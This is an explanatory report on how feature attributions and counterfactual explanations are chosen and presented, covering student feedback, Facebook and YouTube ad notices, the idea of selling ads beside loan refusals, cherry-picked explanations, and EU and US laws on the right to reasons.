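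Swamy asked 15 experts in learning science how they would react to such conflicts. The experts read about pairs of teaching assistants and pairs of equally accurate models that gave slightly different reasons for the same prediction, then completely different reasons, and finally different predictions. Their trust in the teaching assistants stayed about the same, but their trust in the models fell as the conflict grew. Three of the experts couldn't believe that two models of the same design would make the same prediction for different reasons, although the retraining had produced this result.

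The experts had some grounds for the double standard. Several pointed out that teaching assistants can answer follow-up questions or that they know the students personally. But six said that the models lacked complete information, although Swamy had told them that the models and the assistants had the same information. Some chose to act on a model's reasons even when they didn't trust the model.

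Swamy tried to make the explanations more consistent by also training the network on student records that had been slightly altered to cause wrong predictions. In one course, this cut the share of features that CEM marked as important from 18% to 5% without reducing accuracy. It didn't reliably help LIME or SHAP, and in a small linear algebra course it made their scores more variable.

### Explanations for students

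Students may soon receive these explanations as advice written by a language model. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) had language models select the relevant points from the output of LIME, CEM or MC-LIME and write short feedback based on them. MC-LIME searches for the fewest LIME features that would have to change to reverse a prediction. In a test, 114 university students preferred the written versions to the original explanations 89.5% of the time.

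Random choices would have favoured a written version 75% of the time, because each set of four explanations contained three written versions and one original. The preference is real but less overwhelming than it looks. The researchers told the students that the explanations concerned their own performance, but the feedback came from existing course records, so the students couldn't notice mistakes about their own habits, as a real recipient might.

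Fluent feedback can also go beyond the attribution it is based on. With one set of instructions, only 45% of the texts based on LIME relied solely on its results, according to an assessment done mostly by a language model. With most of the other instructions, over 90% did. A student reading the text could not easily tell whether it relied solely on the attribution, or which explanation method was used.

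Swamy and colleagues also report that, in a simulation, the feedback could improve average performance by 13.5% with LIME, 14.2% with CEM and 20.7% with MC-LIME. Each student chose an action, such as studying more regularly. The researchers then raised the matching features in a simulated student's record and ran a prediction model again. The result shows that the model's predictions responded to those features, but it doesn't show that anyone learned more. MC-LIME had an advantage because it looks for changes that reverse a prediction.

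However, an earlier attempt they cite to personalise interventions with explanations brought limited learning gains compared with expert feedback. Colleges are still interested in sending such advice. In a conference session called *From Prediction to Persuasion*, Addington (2026) proposed using attributions to write personal messages with specific steps for students at risk of dropping out. As with Dana's chart, the attributions alone wouldn't show which steps would work, so a college would need to test the steps in a trial with students.

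## What are people told about advertisements, and could advertising money influence explanations?

Facebook and YouTube let people click on an advertisement to ask why they are seeing it. Researchers who bought advertisements to test these notices found that they often left out the advertiser's targeting choices, and that Facebook's sometimes implied choices the advertiser had never made. Advertising could also distort explanations of more serious decisions. If a bank sold advertising space beside its refusals, some explanations would earn it more than others, although so far the evidence for this comes from a simulation.

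### One reason out of several

An advertiser on Facebook can choose an audience by age, place, interests, behaviour or a list of contact details. Facebook then runs an auction among the advertisers competing to reach each person. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested how much of this process the "Why am I seeing this?" notice revealed in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They recruited 35 people, mostly colleagues and relatives, whose browsers recorded every advertisement and notice. They then bought advertisements aimed at them and compared the notices with the settings they had chosen. Ninety-six of their campaigns reached at least one of the 35.

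A typical notice gave one reason, such as an interest in electronic music. It then said there might be other reasons, and mentioned an age range and a place. In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted two or three attributes at once. Every recipient had all of these attributes, but no notice gave more than one of them.

When the attributes were of the same type, the notice always showed the most common one. For an advertisement aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it showed video games. When the types differed, demographic attributes took precedence, followed by interests, contact details and behaviour.

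People learn less from a notice that gives the most common attribute than from one that gives the rarer one, and advertisers can use this to hide what they are doing. An advertiser targeting a sensitive behaviour could also require that people use Facebook on a mobile device, as two billion people did, and the notice would probably mention only the device. According to Quartz's *"Why am I seeing this" ad explanations on Facebook are incomplete*, Facebook replied that its review process aims to catch malicious advertisers before their advertisements run.

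The notices also never mentioned exclusions, so someone who saw an advertisement meant for everyone except parents would not have learned that parents were excluded. In 65 campaigns, the researchers chose no location, yet every notice said that the advertiser might want to reach people where the recipient was. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading, and reserve "incorrect" for notices that state a false reason. Their examples show that notices can mislead people, but the sample was too small to show how often they do.

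These notices are usually not feature attributions, because they don't explain a model's prediction. Facebook's notice showed a setting that the advertiser had entered, which is much easier to get right. But someone still had to decide which setting to show, just as someone has to decide which features to show in a chart that lists only the top few. If Dana's bank gave only one reason for refusing her, it could truthfully name any of the four features that lowered her score.

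### When an algorithm picks the audience

Meta, which owns Facebook, has since encouraged advertisers to let its algorithms find the audience. With Meta's Advantage+ tool, an advertiser can leave out interests and demographics, and the system looks for likely customers based on people's past purchases, browsing and similarity to one another. A notice can then list the advertiser's settings accurately without indicating why a particular person saw the advertisement.

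In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) looked for signs of this in 3,868 advertisements that 201 Facebook users had collected. They focused on those for local services and events, where a full explanation should mention either the place or something the person had done. For 67% of these, the notice gave only generic reasons, such as being an adult in the United States. Another 17% mentioned an interest, and 16% mentioned activity, such as visiting the advertiser's website. These shares add up to 100% without a category for notices that named a town, so it isn't clear how the study counted any that did. Meta doesn't disclose which advertisements use Advantage+, so the tool is a likely but unconfirmed cause of the generic notices.

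The notices are also supposed to help people control what they see. Castleman and Korolova asked a random half of the participants to mark "See less" for one topic, either parenting or body weight control, and measured the average share of advertisements related to it:

| Topic and group | At the start | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did nothing | 13.0% | 19.1% |
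| Body weight, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, did nothing | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Their conclusion that the control is ineffective is too strong. It rests on the lack of significant differences between the groups, but with only 74 users of the control and at most 22 advertisements per person, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. For both topics, the people who used the control did better than those who didn't. The study itself probably caused the rise in weight-related advertisements, because it sent participants who had seen none to the websites of companies such as WeightWatchers.

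The result for the notices is clearer. A week after people had asked to see less of a topic, most notices on related advertisements were still generic, so people couldn't find out why their request had not worked.

On YouTube, the notice explaining why an advertisement appears can depend on the video. In *Marketing to Children Through Online Targeted Advertising*, Medjkoune, Goga and Senechal (2023) told Google to show one campaign only on the videos they had chosen, ten for children and ten for adults. On the adult videos, the notice correctly gave the video as the reason. On the children's videos, it said that personalisation was off and that the advertisement depended on other factors, such as the time or the viewer's location. That may be true, but it leaves out the advertiser's only choice, which was to show the advertisement on those videos.

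Medjkoune and colleagues also used the notices to estimate that 7% of advertisements on children's videos were aimed at particular videos. Since the notice hid this kind of targeting in their own test, the real share could be higher.

### The Digital Services Act

Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give people meaningful information about the main parameters that determine who sees an advertisement and, where applicable, how to change them. This seems to cover an algorithm's choices as well as the advertiser's. But platforms have some discretion over which parameters count as "main", and it is unclear whether disclosing one attribute out of three would be enough. Medjkoune and colleagues argue that Google's notices on children's videos are not "meaningful" in the Act's sense.

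Article 39 also requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a public, searchable repository of their advertisements. According to Mondaq's *The EU raises the bar on ad transparency*, each entry must show whether and how the advertiser targeted the advertisement, including whom it was not intended to reach. The repository should therefore reveal the exclusions that Facebook's notices omitted, but only to people who search it.

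Enforcement has concentrated on these repositories:

- **X.** In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network €120 million, partly for defects in its repository. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the Act. The Commission approved X's plan for putting things right in July 2026, as reported in MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).
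- **TikTok.** After preliminary findings against it in May 2025, TikTok made binding commitments to show advertisements in its repository as users see them and to update it faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.
- **Meta.** On December 3, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a provisional finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. It concerns how Meta assesses and reduces that risk.

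None of these cases depended on whether the notice beside an advertisement gave the right reason. In November 2026, the Commission also asked for evidence to help it write guidelines, but these guidelines too are for repositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026).

The duties will soon apply to new kinds of service. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August, with compliance due by the end of December. The Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the Act has not yet made it clearer how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from harming users.

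### Explanations for advertisers and engineers

Advertisers want to know why one advertisement does well and another fails. Platforms predict how likely people are to click, and a low prediction can make an advertisement more expensive and less visible, but advertisers can't inspect the platform's model. In *Against Opacity*, Yang, Ongpin and colleagues (2023) trained their own model to predict from an advertisement's text, images and campaign data whether its click rate will be below average, average or above average.

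Yang and colleagues then drew heat maps of the network's attention over each banner. On a banner for home broadband with a high predicted click rate, the map highlighted a monitor and a game controller. On a rival's banner with a low predicted click rate, it highlighted a woman in the background. They concluded that she had hurt the banner's performance.

The map only weakly supports that conclusion. Attention weights have no sign, so they can't show whether a region raised or lowered the prediction. As with the heat maps of foxes, they also don't show what the network responded to within the region. The network is also only a substitute for the platform's model. An advertiser could get a better answer by running the banner with and without the woman and comparing the clicks.

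Engineers face a related problem with ranking models, which put search results, products or advertisements in order. One common type, LambdaMART, adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström, in *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, compared explanations of such models on three sets of search data. Besides LIME and KernelSHAP, they tested LIRME and EXS, which adapt LIME to ranking, and local permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with others from the data and averages the change in output. These methods did best on four of their measures:

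| Measure | MQ2008 | Microsoft Bing | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output falls after removing the top features | Permutation | Permutation | Permutation |
| Output holds up after removing the bottom features | KernelSHAP | Permutation | LIME |
| Scores match how often the trees used each feature | KernelSHAP | Permutation | Permutation |
| Infidelity | EXS | LIRME | EXS |

No method was consistently the most faithful, and the two methods built for ranking scored best only on infidelity. Permutation importance scored best on the first test for every dataset, but it computes its scores by replacing feature values, which is also how the test removes features. The methods often gave different results, with average rank correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.6.

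Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues also report, with surprise, that random scores beat every real method on a fifth measure, fidelity, for two datasets, MQ2008 and Yahoo. This is probably a mistake, because they define fidelity as a squared error but treat larger values as better. If smaller values are better, random scores came last on both.

The study used no advertising data, so it is only indirect evidence about advertisements. It also explained each item's score separately, but an item's position depends on its rivals' scores too, much as Dana's refusal depended on the pass mark. In an advertising auction, position also depends on bids, so an attribution for the click prediction would not help an advertiser who had simply been outbid.

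### Selling the space beside a refusal

Companies rarely explain automated decisions to consumers. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) suggest that a central reason may be that nobody has found a way to make money from it. They propose an "explanation platform" that sells advertising space beside explanations. Suppose an employer's software rejects a job applicant, who asks why. The software picks an explanation, such as that the applicant would have got an interview with some experience of Python, a programming language. Advertisers then take about a tenth of a second to bid for the space beside it. A company selling Python courses wins, and the employer and the platform share the payment.

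The applicant might benefit, since the alternative is often no explanation, and a course could be what they need. But Greene and colleagues also describe how the money could corrupt the explanation. A decision usually has several counterfactual explanations, and the employer chooses which one to show. If business schools pay more than Python courses, the employer has a reason to tell the applicant to get an MBA.

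Dana's bank would have the same choice. It could truthfully tell her that a better payment record and lower credit use would have been enough, or that six more past loans would have been. If loan companies paid ten times as much per click as budgeting apps, the bank would earn more by telling her about the loans, which could leave her deeper in debt.

### Where the 110% comes from

Greene and colleagues estimated how much a lender could gain from such choices. They trained a model on the German loan data and generated counterfactual explanations for 330 applicants. They assumed that rejected applicants would click as often as people click on search advertisements, and that accepted applicants would click as rarely as people do on ordinary banners. They also assumed that four features (property, housing, telephone and employment) would bring ten times the usual price per click:

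| Applicant | Chance of a click | Price per click, ordinary or valuable feature | Expected revenue per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 2.56% | $3.44 or $34.40 | 8.8 or 88 cents |
| Accepted | 0.52% | $0.86 or $8.60 | 0.45 or 4.5 cents |

An explanation earns the higher amount if it mentions at least one valuable feature. First, the researchers ran the explanation software with its standard settings. Then they told it to look for explanations that used only the four valuable features, and to try others only if that failed. They scaled the results up to 75.5 million credit card applications, their estimate for one year in the United States. The published revenues imply these counts:

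| Applicants | Explanations with a valuable feature, standard settings | The same, favouring valuable features | Revenue, standard | Revenue, favouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 rejected | 15 | 39 | $3.55 million | $7.90 million |
| 289 accepted | 69 | 136 | $0.93 million | $1.55 million |
| **330** | **84** | **175** | **$4.48 million** | **$9.45 million** |

For example, with standard settings, 26 rejected applicants bring in 8.8 cents each and 15 bring in 88 cents each, for a total of about $15.50. Each of the 330 applicants represents about 229,000 real applications, so the total scales up to $3.55 million. Favouring the valuable features raises total revenue by 110%.

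In the paper's text, the higher search prices apply to rejected applicants, as above, but in its table of assumptions they apply to accepted applicants. Only the prices in the text reproduce the published revenues. With the table's prices, revenue would rise from about $4.6 million to $8.2 million, or 77%.

Greene and colleagues acknowledge that the increase also depends on the assumption that some features are worth ten times as much as others. If those features were worth only twice as much, the same change in explanations would raise revenue by about 37%.

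### Would a lender do it?

The 110% increase only takes advertising revenue per application from about 6 cents to 12.5 cents, which a bank might not think worth the complaints. But favouring profitable features costs the bank almost nothing, because it doesn't affect which loans the bank makes.

One of the cruder strategies that Greene and colleagues also simulated added a valuable feature to every explanation that lacked one, whether or not the applicant needed to change it. This raised revenue by 151%. Such an explanation breaks the rule that every change listed should be necessary, but in most cases applicants who made all the listed changes would still be approved.

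Raising the model's approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased revenue by 229%, because more people were rejected and saw the higher-paying advertisements. Combining the higher threshold with the added features increased revenue by 907%.

These last two figures are less alarming than they look. The published revenues imply that the stricter threshold rejects 218 of the 330 applicants instead of 41. Without the added features, the extra advertising revenue comes to about 25 cents for each additional rejection. A bank would normally lose much more than that by turning away a good customer, a loss the simulation leaves out. Greene and colleagues suggest that the strategy might tempt lenders when lending earns them almost nothing. Their example of fake job advertisements is more convincing, because a firm that never meant to hire anyone loses nothing by rejecting every applicant.

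All of this is hypothetical, since Greene and colleagues present the platform as a new idea and give no example of a lender or employer that uses one. They also simulated only counterfactual explanations. They expect attributions to be worth less to advertisers because applicants can't learn from a list of scores which changes would be enough to change the decision. Even so, advertising money could also influence a bank's choice of attribution method. Dana's past loans rank first under the gradient and third in her bar chart, so a bank paid by loan companies would prefer the gradient.

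Limiting what advertisers can bid on could weaken the incentive. Greene and colleagues describe a broader kind of targeting, in which advertisers choose only the type of decision, such as a credit card application. The bank would then earn the same whichever features its explanation mentioned, though it could still earn more from rejections than from approvals.

They also call for independent audits of explanation quality. An auditor with access to the bank's software could rerun it with standard settings and count how often each feature appeared. In the simulation, this would have easily exposed the favouritism, because valuable features appeared in 95% of rejected applicants' explanations, compared with 37% under the standard settings.

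## Who decides which explanation a person receives, and what does the law require?

The organisation that makes a decision usually also decides how to explain it. Dana's bank chooses the explanation method, its baseline and other settings, how many reasons to list and, if it has produced several explanations, which one to send. Dana sees only one letter, so she can't tell whether another method would have put a different feature first. A rejected job applicant is in the same position. European and American law give people a right to reasons for some of these decisions but leave much of the choice of explanation to the organisation.

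This can matter even if the bank is honest. When methods disagree, practitioners often choose between them by reputation or intuition, and whoever set up the bank's software may have kept the defaults. But a bank can also have a motive to prefer one true explanation over another, such as avoiding a discrimination complaint or earning more from the page, as in the advertising simulation.

### Leaving out the awkward reason

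*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of selective disclosure. A provider has a set of explanations its procedure can produce and a criterion for ranking them, such as preferring the fewest changes to the input. The provider cherry-picks if it discloses any explanation other than the top-ranked one.

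In their example, Bob decides on loans using income, gender and years worked, and he rejects Alice. He tells her that he would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. But Bob could also have told her that he would have accepted her if she had identified as male. That explanation involves one change instead of two, so by his stated preference he should have given it to her.

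Everything Bob told Alice was true and his advice worked, so she had no reason to suspect anything. She lost two years and never learned that she might have had grounds for a complaint.

Under this definition, a provider cherry-picks only if it breaks its own rule. If Bob had announced that he never mentions features applicants can't change, he could have sent Alice the same letter without cherry-picking. There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because applicants can't act on advice to change their gender, but Alice would have known just as little. Hinns and colleagues set aside whether a provider's rule is fair.

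A provider can also choose the rule after seeing the results. In another of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Two of the five possible explanations are:

| The lender would have approved her if she had | Features changed | Distance from her current details |
|---|---|---|
| earned €28,000 and been a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been a year older | 3 | 1.025 |

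A lender that prefers the fewest changes will give the first explanation, and one that prefers the smallest distance, measured after rescaling the features, will give the second. Both criteria are standard. A lender that wants to hide the role of gender can look at the whole list and then say that it ranks by distance.

### Could an auditor find out?

Hinns and colleagues tested this on census records, using DiCE's random search to generate counterfactuals. Their hypothetical provider avoided explanations that involved changing a person's sex, marital status or family relationship, while claiming to follow an ordinary ranking rule. The auditor had the provider's code and settings and could rerun everything.

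When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, rerunning the procedure revealed the cherry-picking, because some people had closer counterfactuals than the ones they received. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes, none of the first ten cases showed a discrepancy, but eight of the first 100 did.

Full access therefore helps if the stated rule separates the explanations clearly and the auditor checks enough cases. But the auditor still can't tell whether the provider has disclosed everything it tried. A bank could run the search with 50 different random seeds and publish only the one whose results it liked. An auditor could reproduce those results perfectly without learning about the other 49 runs.

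Auditors who don't know the seeds are worse off. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 people, where one run in each pair could change any feature and the other had to leave the sensitive ones alone. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so an auditor couldn't reliably identify it by the number of changes. Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible in almost all realistic conditions when an auditor has only the explanations.

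These results concern detecting selective disclosure, which can be much harder than detecting what it conceals. Unlike Alice, an auditor who can query Bob's model can change her gender in the input, leave her other details alone and see the decision flip. By repeating this for every rejected applicant, the auditor could measure how often gender alone decides the outcome, without using any explanation method. The auditor would have to look separately for features that stand in for gender.

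The experiments covered only counterfactuals, but attributions allow similar freedom to choose an explanation, as when Dana's gradient differed from her bars. Hinns and colleagues also cite research showing that developers can build biased models whose LIME and SHAP explanations look unbiased.

They mainly recommend fixing and publishing the procedure in advance, including the method, the ranking rule, the settings, the random seeds and the amount of computation. They also want industries such as banking to agree on shared standards. The second proposal is stronger, since a bank that writes its own procedure can try several before publishing one. Whoever writes a shared standard would still have to decide whether explanations should mention gender and age.

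### What the law specifies

Three sets of rules cover many refusals of credit, and the two European ones can also cover jobs:

| Rule | Decisions covered | Method | Standard of accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | None required | Must describe what the organisation actually did | None specified |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | None named | "Clear and meaningful" | None specified |
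| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit | Two given as examples | Must accurately describe the factors actually used | None specified |

### A phone contract in Austria

In the leading European case, a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

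In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. Its main purpose is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. The Court added that a national court could accept a statement of the extent to which a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. Such a statement resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require it.

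The words "actually applied" rule out false explanations but allow more than one true explanation. The gradient, the bars and both of Dana's counterfactuals all describe the formula her bank applied. Bob's letter is a harder case because he correctly described one route to approval but left out a principle he had used. A court might well find his letter inadequate, but someone would first have to discover the omission.

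An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that CK receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which the company treated values alike. The company would also list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the accuracy of this information. But such a disclosure involves other people's data and possibly trade secrets. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a company that objects on these grounds must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. The authority or court may therefore be able to check an explanation that the recipient can't.

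### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help someone refused by a loan officer who had looked at a score. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. High-risk uses include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone has to decide which elements are the main ones, as with the "main parameters" in the Digital Services Act.

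The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027, but did not postpone Article 86 itself. When the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission explained in *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 may apply but has no practical effect. As of December 2026, people will therefore have to wait about another year to use this right.

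The Act's high-risk provisions apply to systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If Dana's bank keeps its existing model, Article 86 may never cover it. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their systems don't change.

A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it applies only where other EU law, notably the GDPR, doesn't already provide the same right. The cases it still covers are important, because a bank or employer can easily put a person between the score and the decision.

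### Principal reasons in the United States

American rules are older and more specific, at least for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give specific principal reasons, at least on request. Telling Dana that she failed to reach a qualifying score would not be enough. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the bank could write "proportion of credit used" without telling Dana that 90% was too high.

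For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. This is a choice of baseline, and it can change the letter. Suppose applicants who barely passed had paid on time 87% of the time, used 30% of their credit and were average in every other way. Under the bank's formula, they would average exactly 50, and Dana's bars would be:

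| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who barely passed |
|---|---|---|
| On-time payment rate | −14 | −5 |
| Credit used | −11 | −12 |
| Months since late payment | −6 | −6 |
| Age | −3 | −3 |
| Number of past loans | +7 | +7 |
| **Total** | **−27** | **−19** |

If the bank gave two reasons, the first method would select her payment rate and credit use, and the second would select her credit use and recent late payment. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, but the choice of method determines which reasons are principal. In this case, if the bank gave all four reasons, she would receive the same reasons under either method.

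Lenders may use other methods that produce substantially similar results. Of anything in the three sets of rules, this comes closest to a test of the method, but the commentary doesn't define how similar the results must be. The gradient would probably fail, because it ranks Dana's past loans first even though they raised her score. The two suggested methods are also designed for formulas that give each factor its own points, like the bank's. A neural network has no such points until someone chooses an attribution method and its settings, including the value function.

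In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, with effect from July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the same three changes, none of which concerns the reasons given for a refusal. The disparate-impact change could still make those reasons less useful. It removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. An applicant who learns that such a practice led to a refusal now has fewer grounds to challenge it under this regulation.

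### When the two sides want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting legal duties of this kind. A developer looking for a fault has no reason to choose a misleading explanation, but a bank wants its refusal to stand and controls the explanation given to an applicant who may want to overturn it. Because the methods leave so much room for choice, the applicant can't show that the bank chose wrongly. Better software wouldn't remove this conflict of interest, so Bordt, Finck and colleagues recommend asking what purpose each legal duty serves and whether something other than an explanation would serve it better.

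An imperfect explanation can still give people somewhere to start a challenge. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that consumers can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without any insight into the reasons. If Dana's letter mentions a late payment three months ago and she has never paid late, she can send the bank proof, whichever method produced the letter. CK's case shows that even a wrong explanation can be useful, because the contradiction between her score and the refusal gave the Austrian court clear signs that the company's information was false. But in 2025 the courts were still working out how to enforce a ruling she had won in an Austrian court in 2019.

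The reply is convincing when the organisation has used a wrong fact or given a reason that looks suspicious, but it doesn't help Alice. Bob gave her a true and sensible reason, which made her less likely to look for another, so she may have been worse off than with no explanation. A court or data protection authority could have the model tested for the role of gender, but somebody would first have to suspect that Bob's letter was incomplete.
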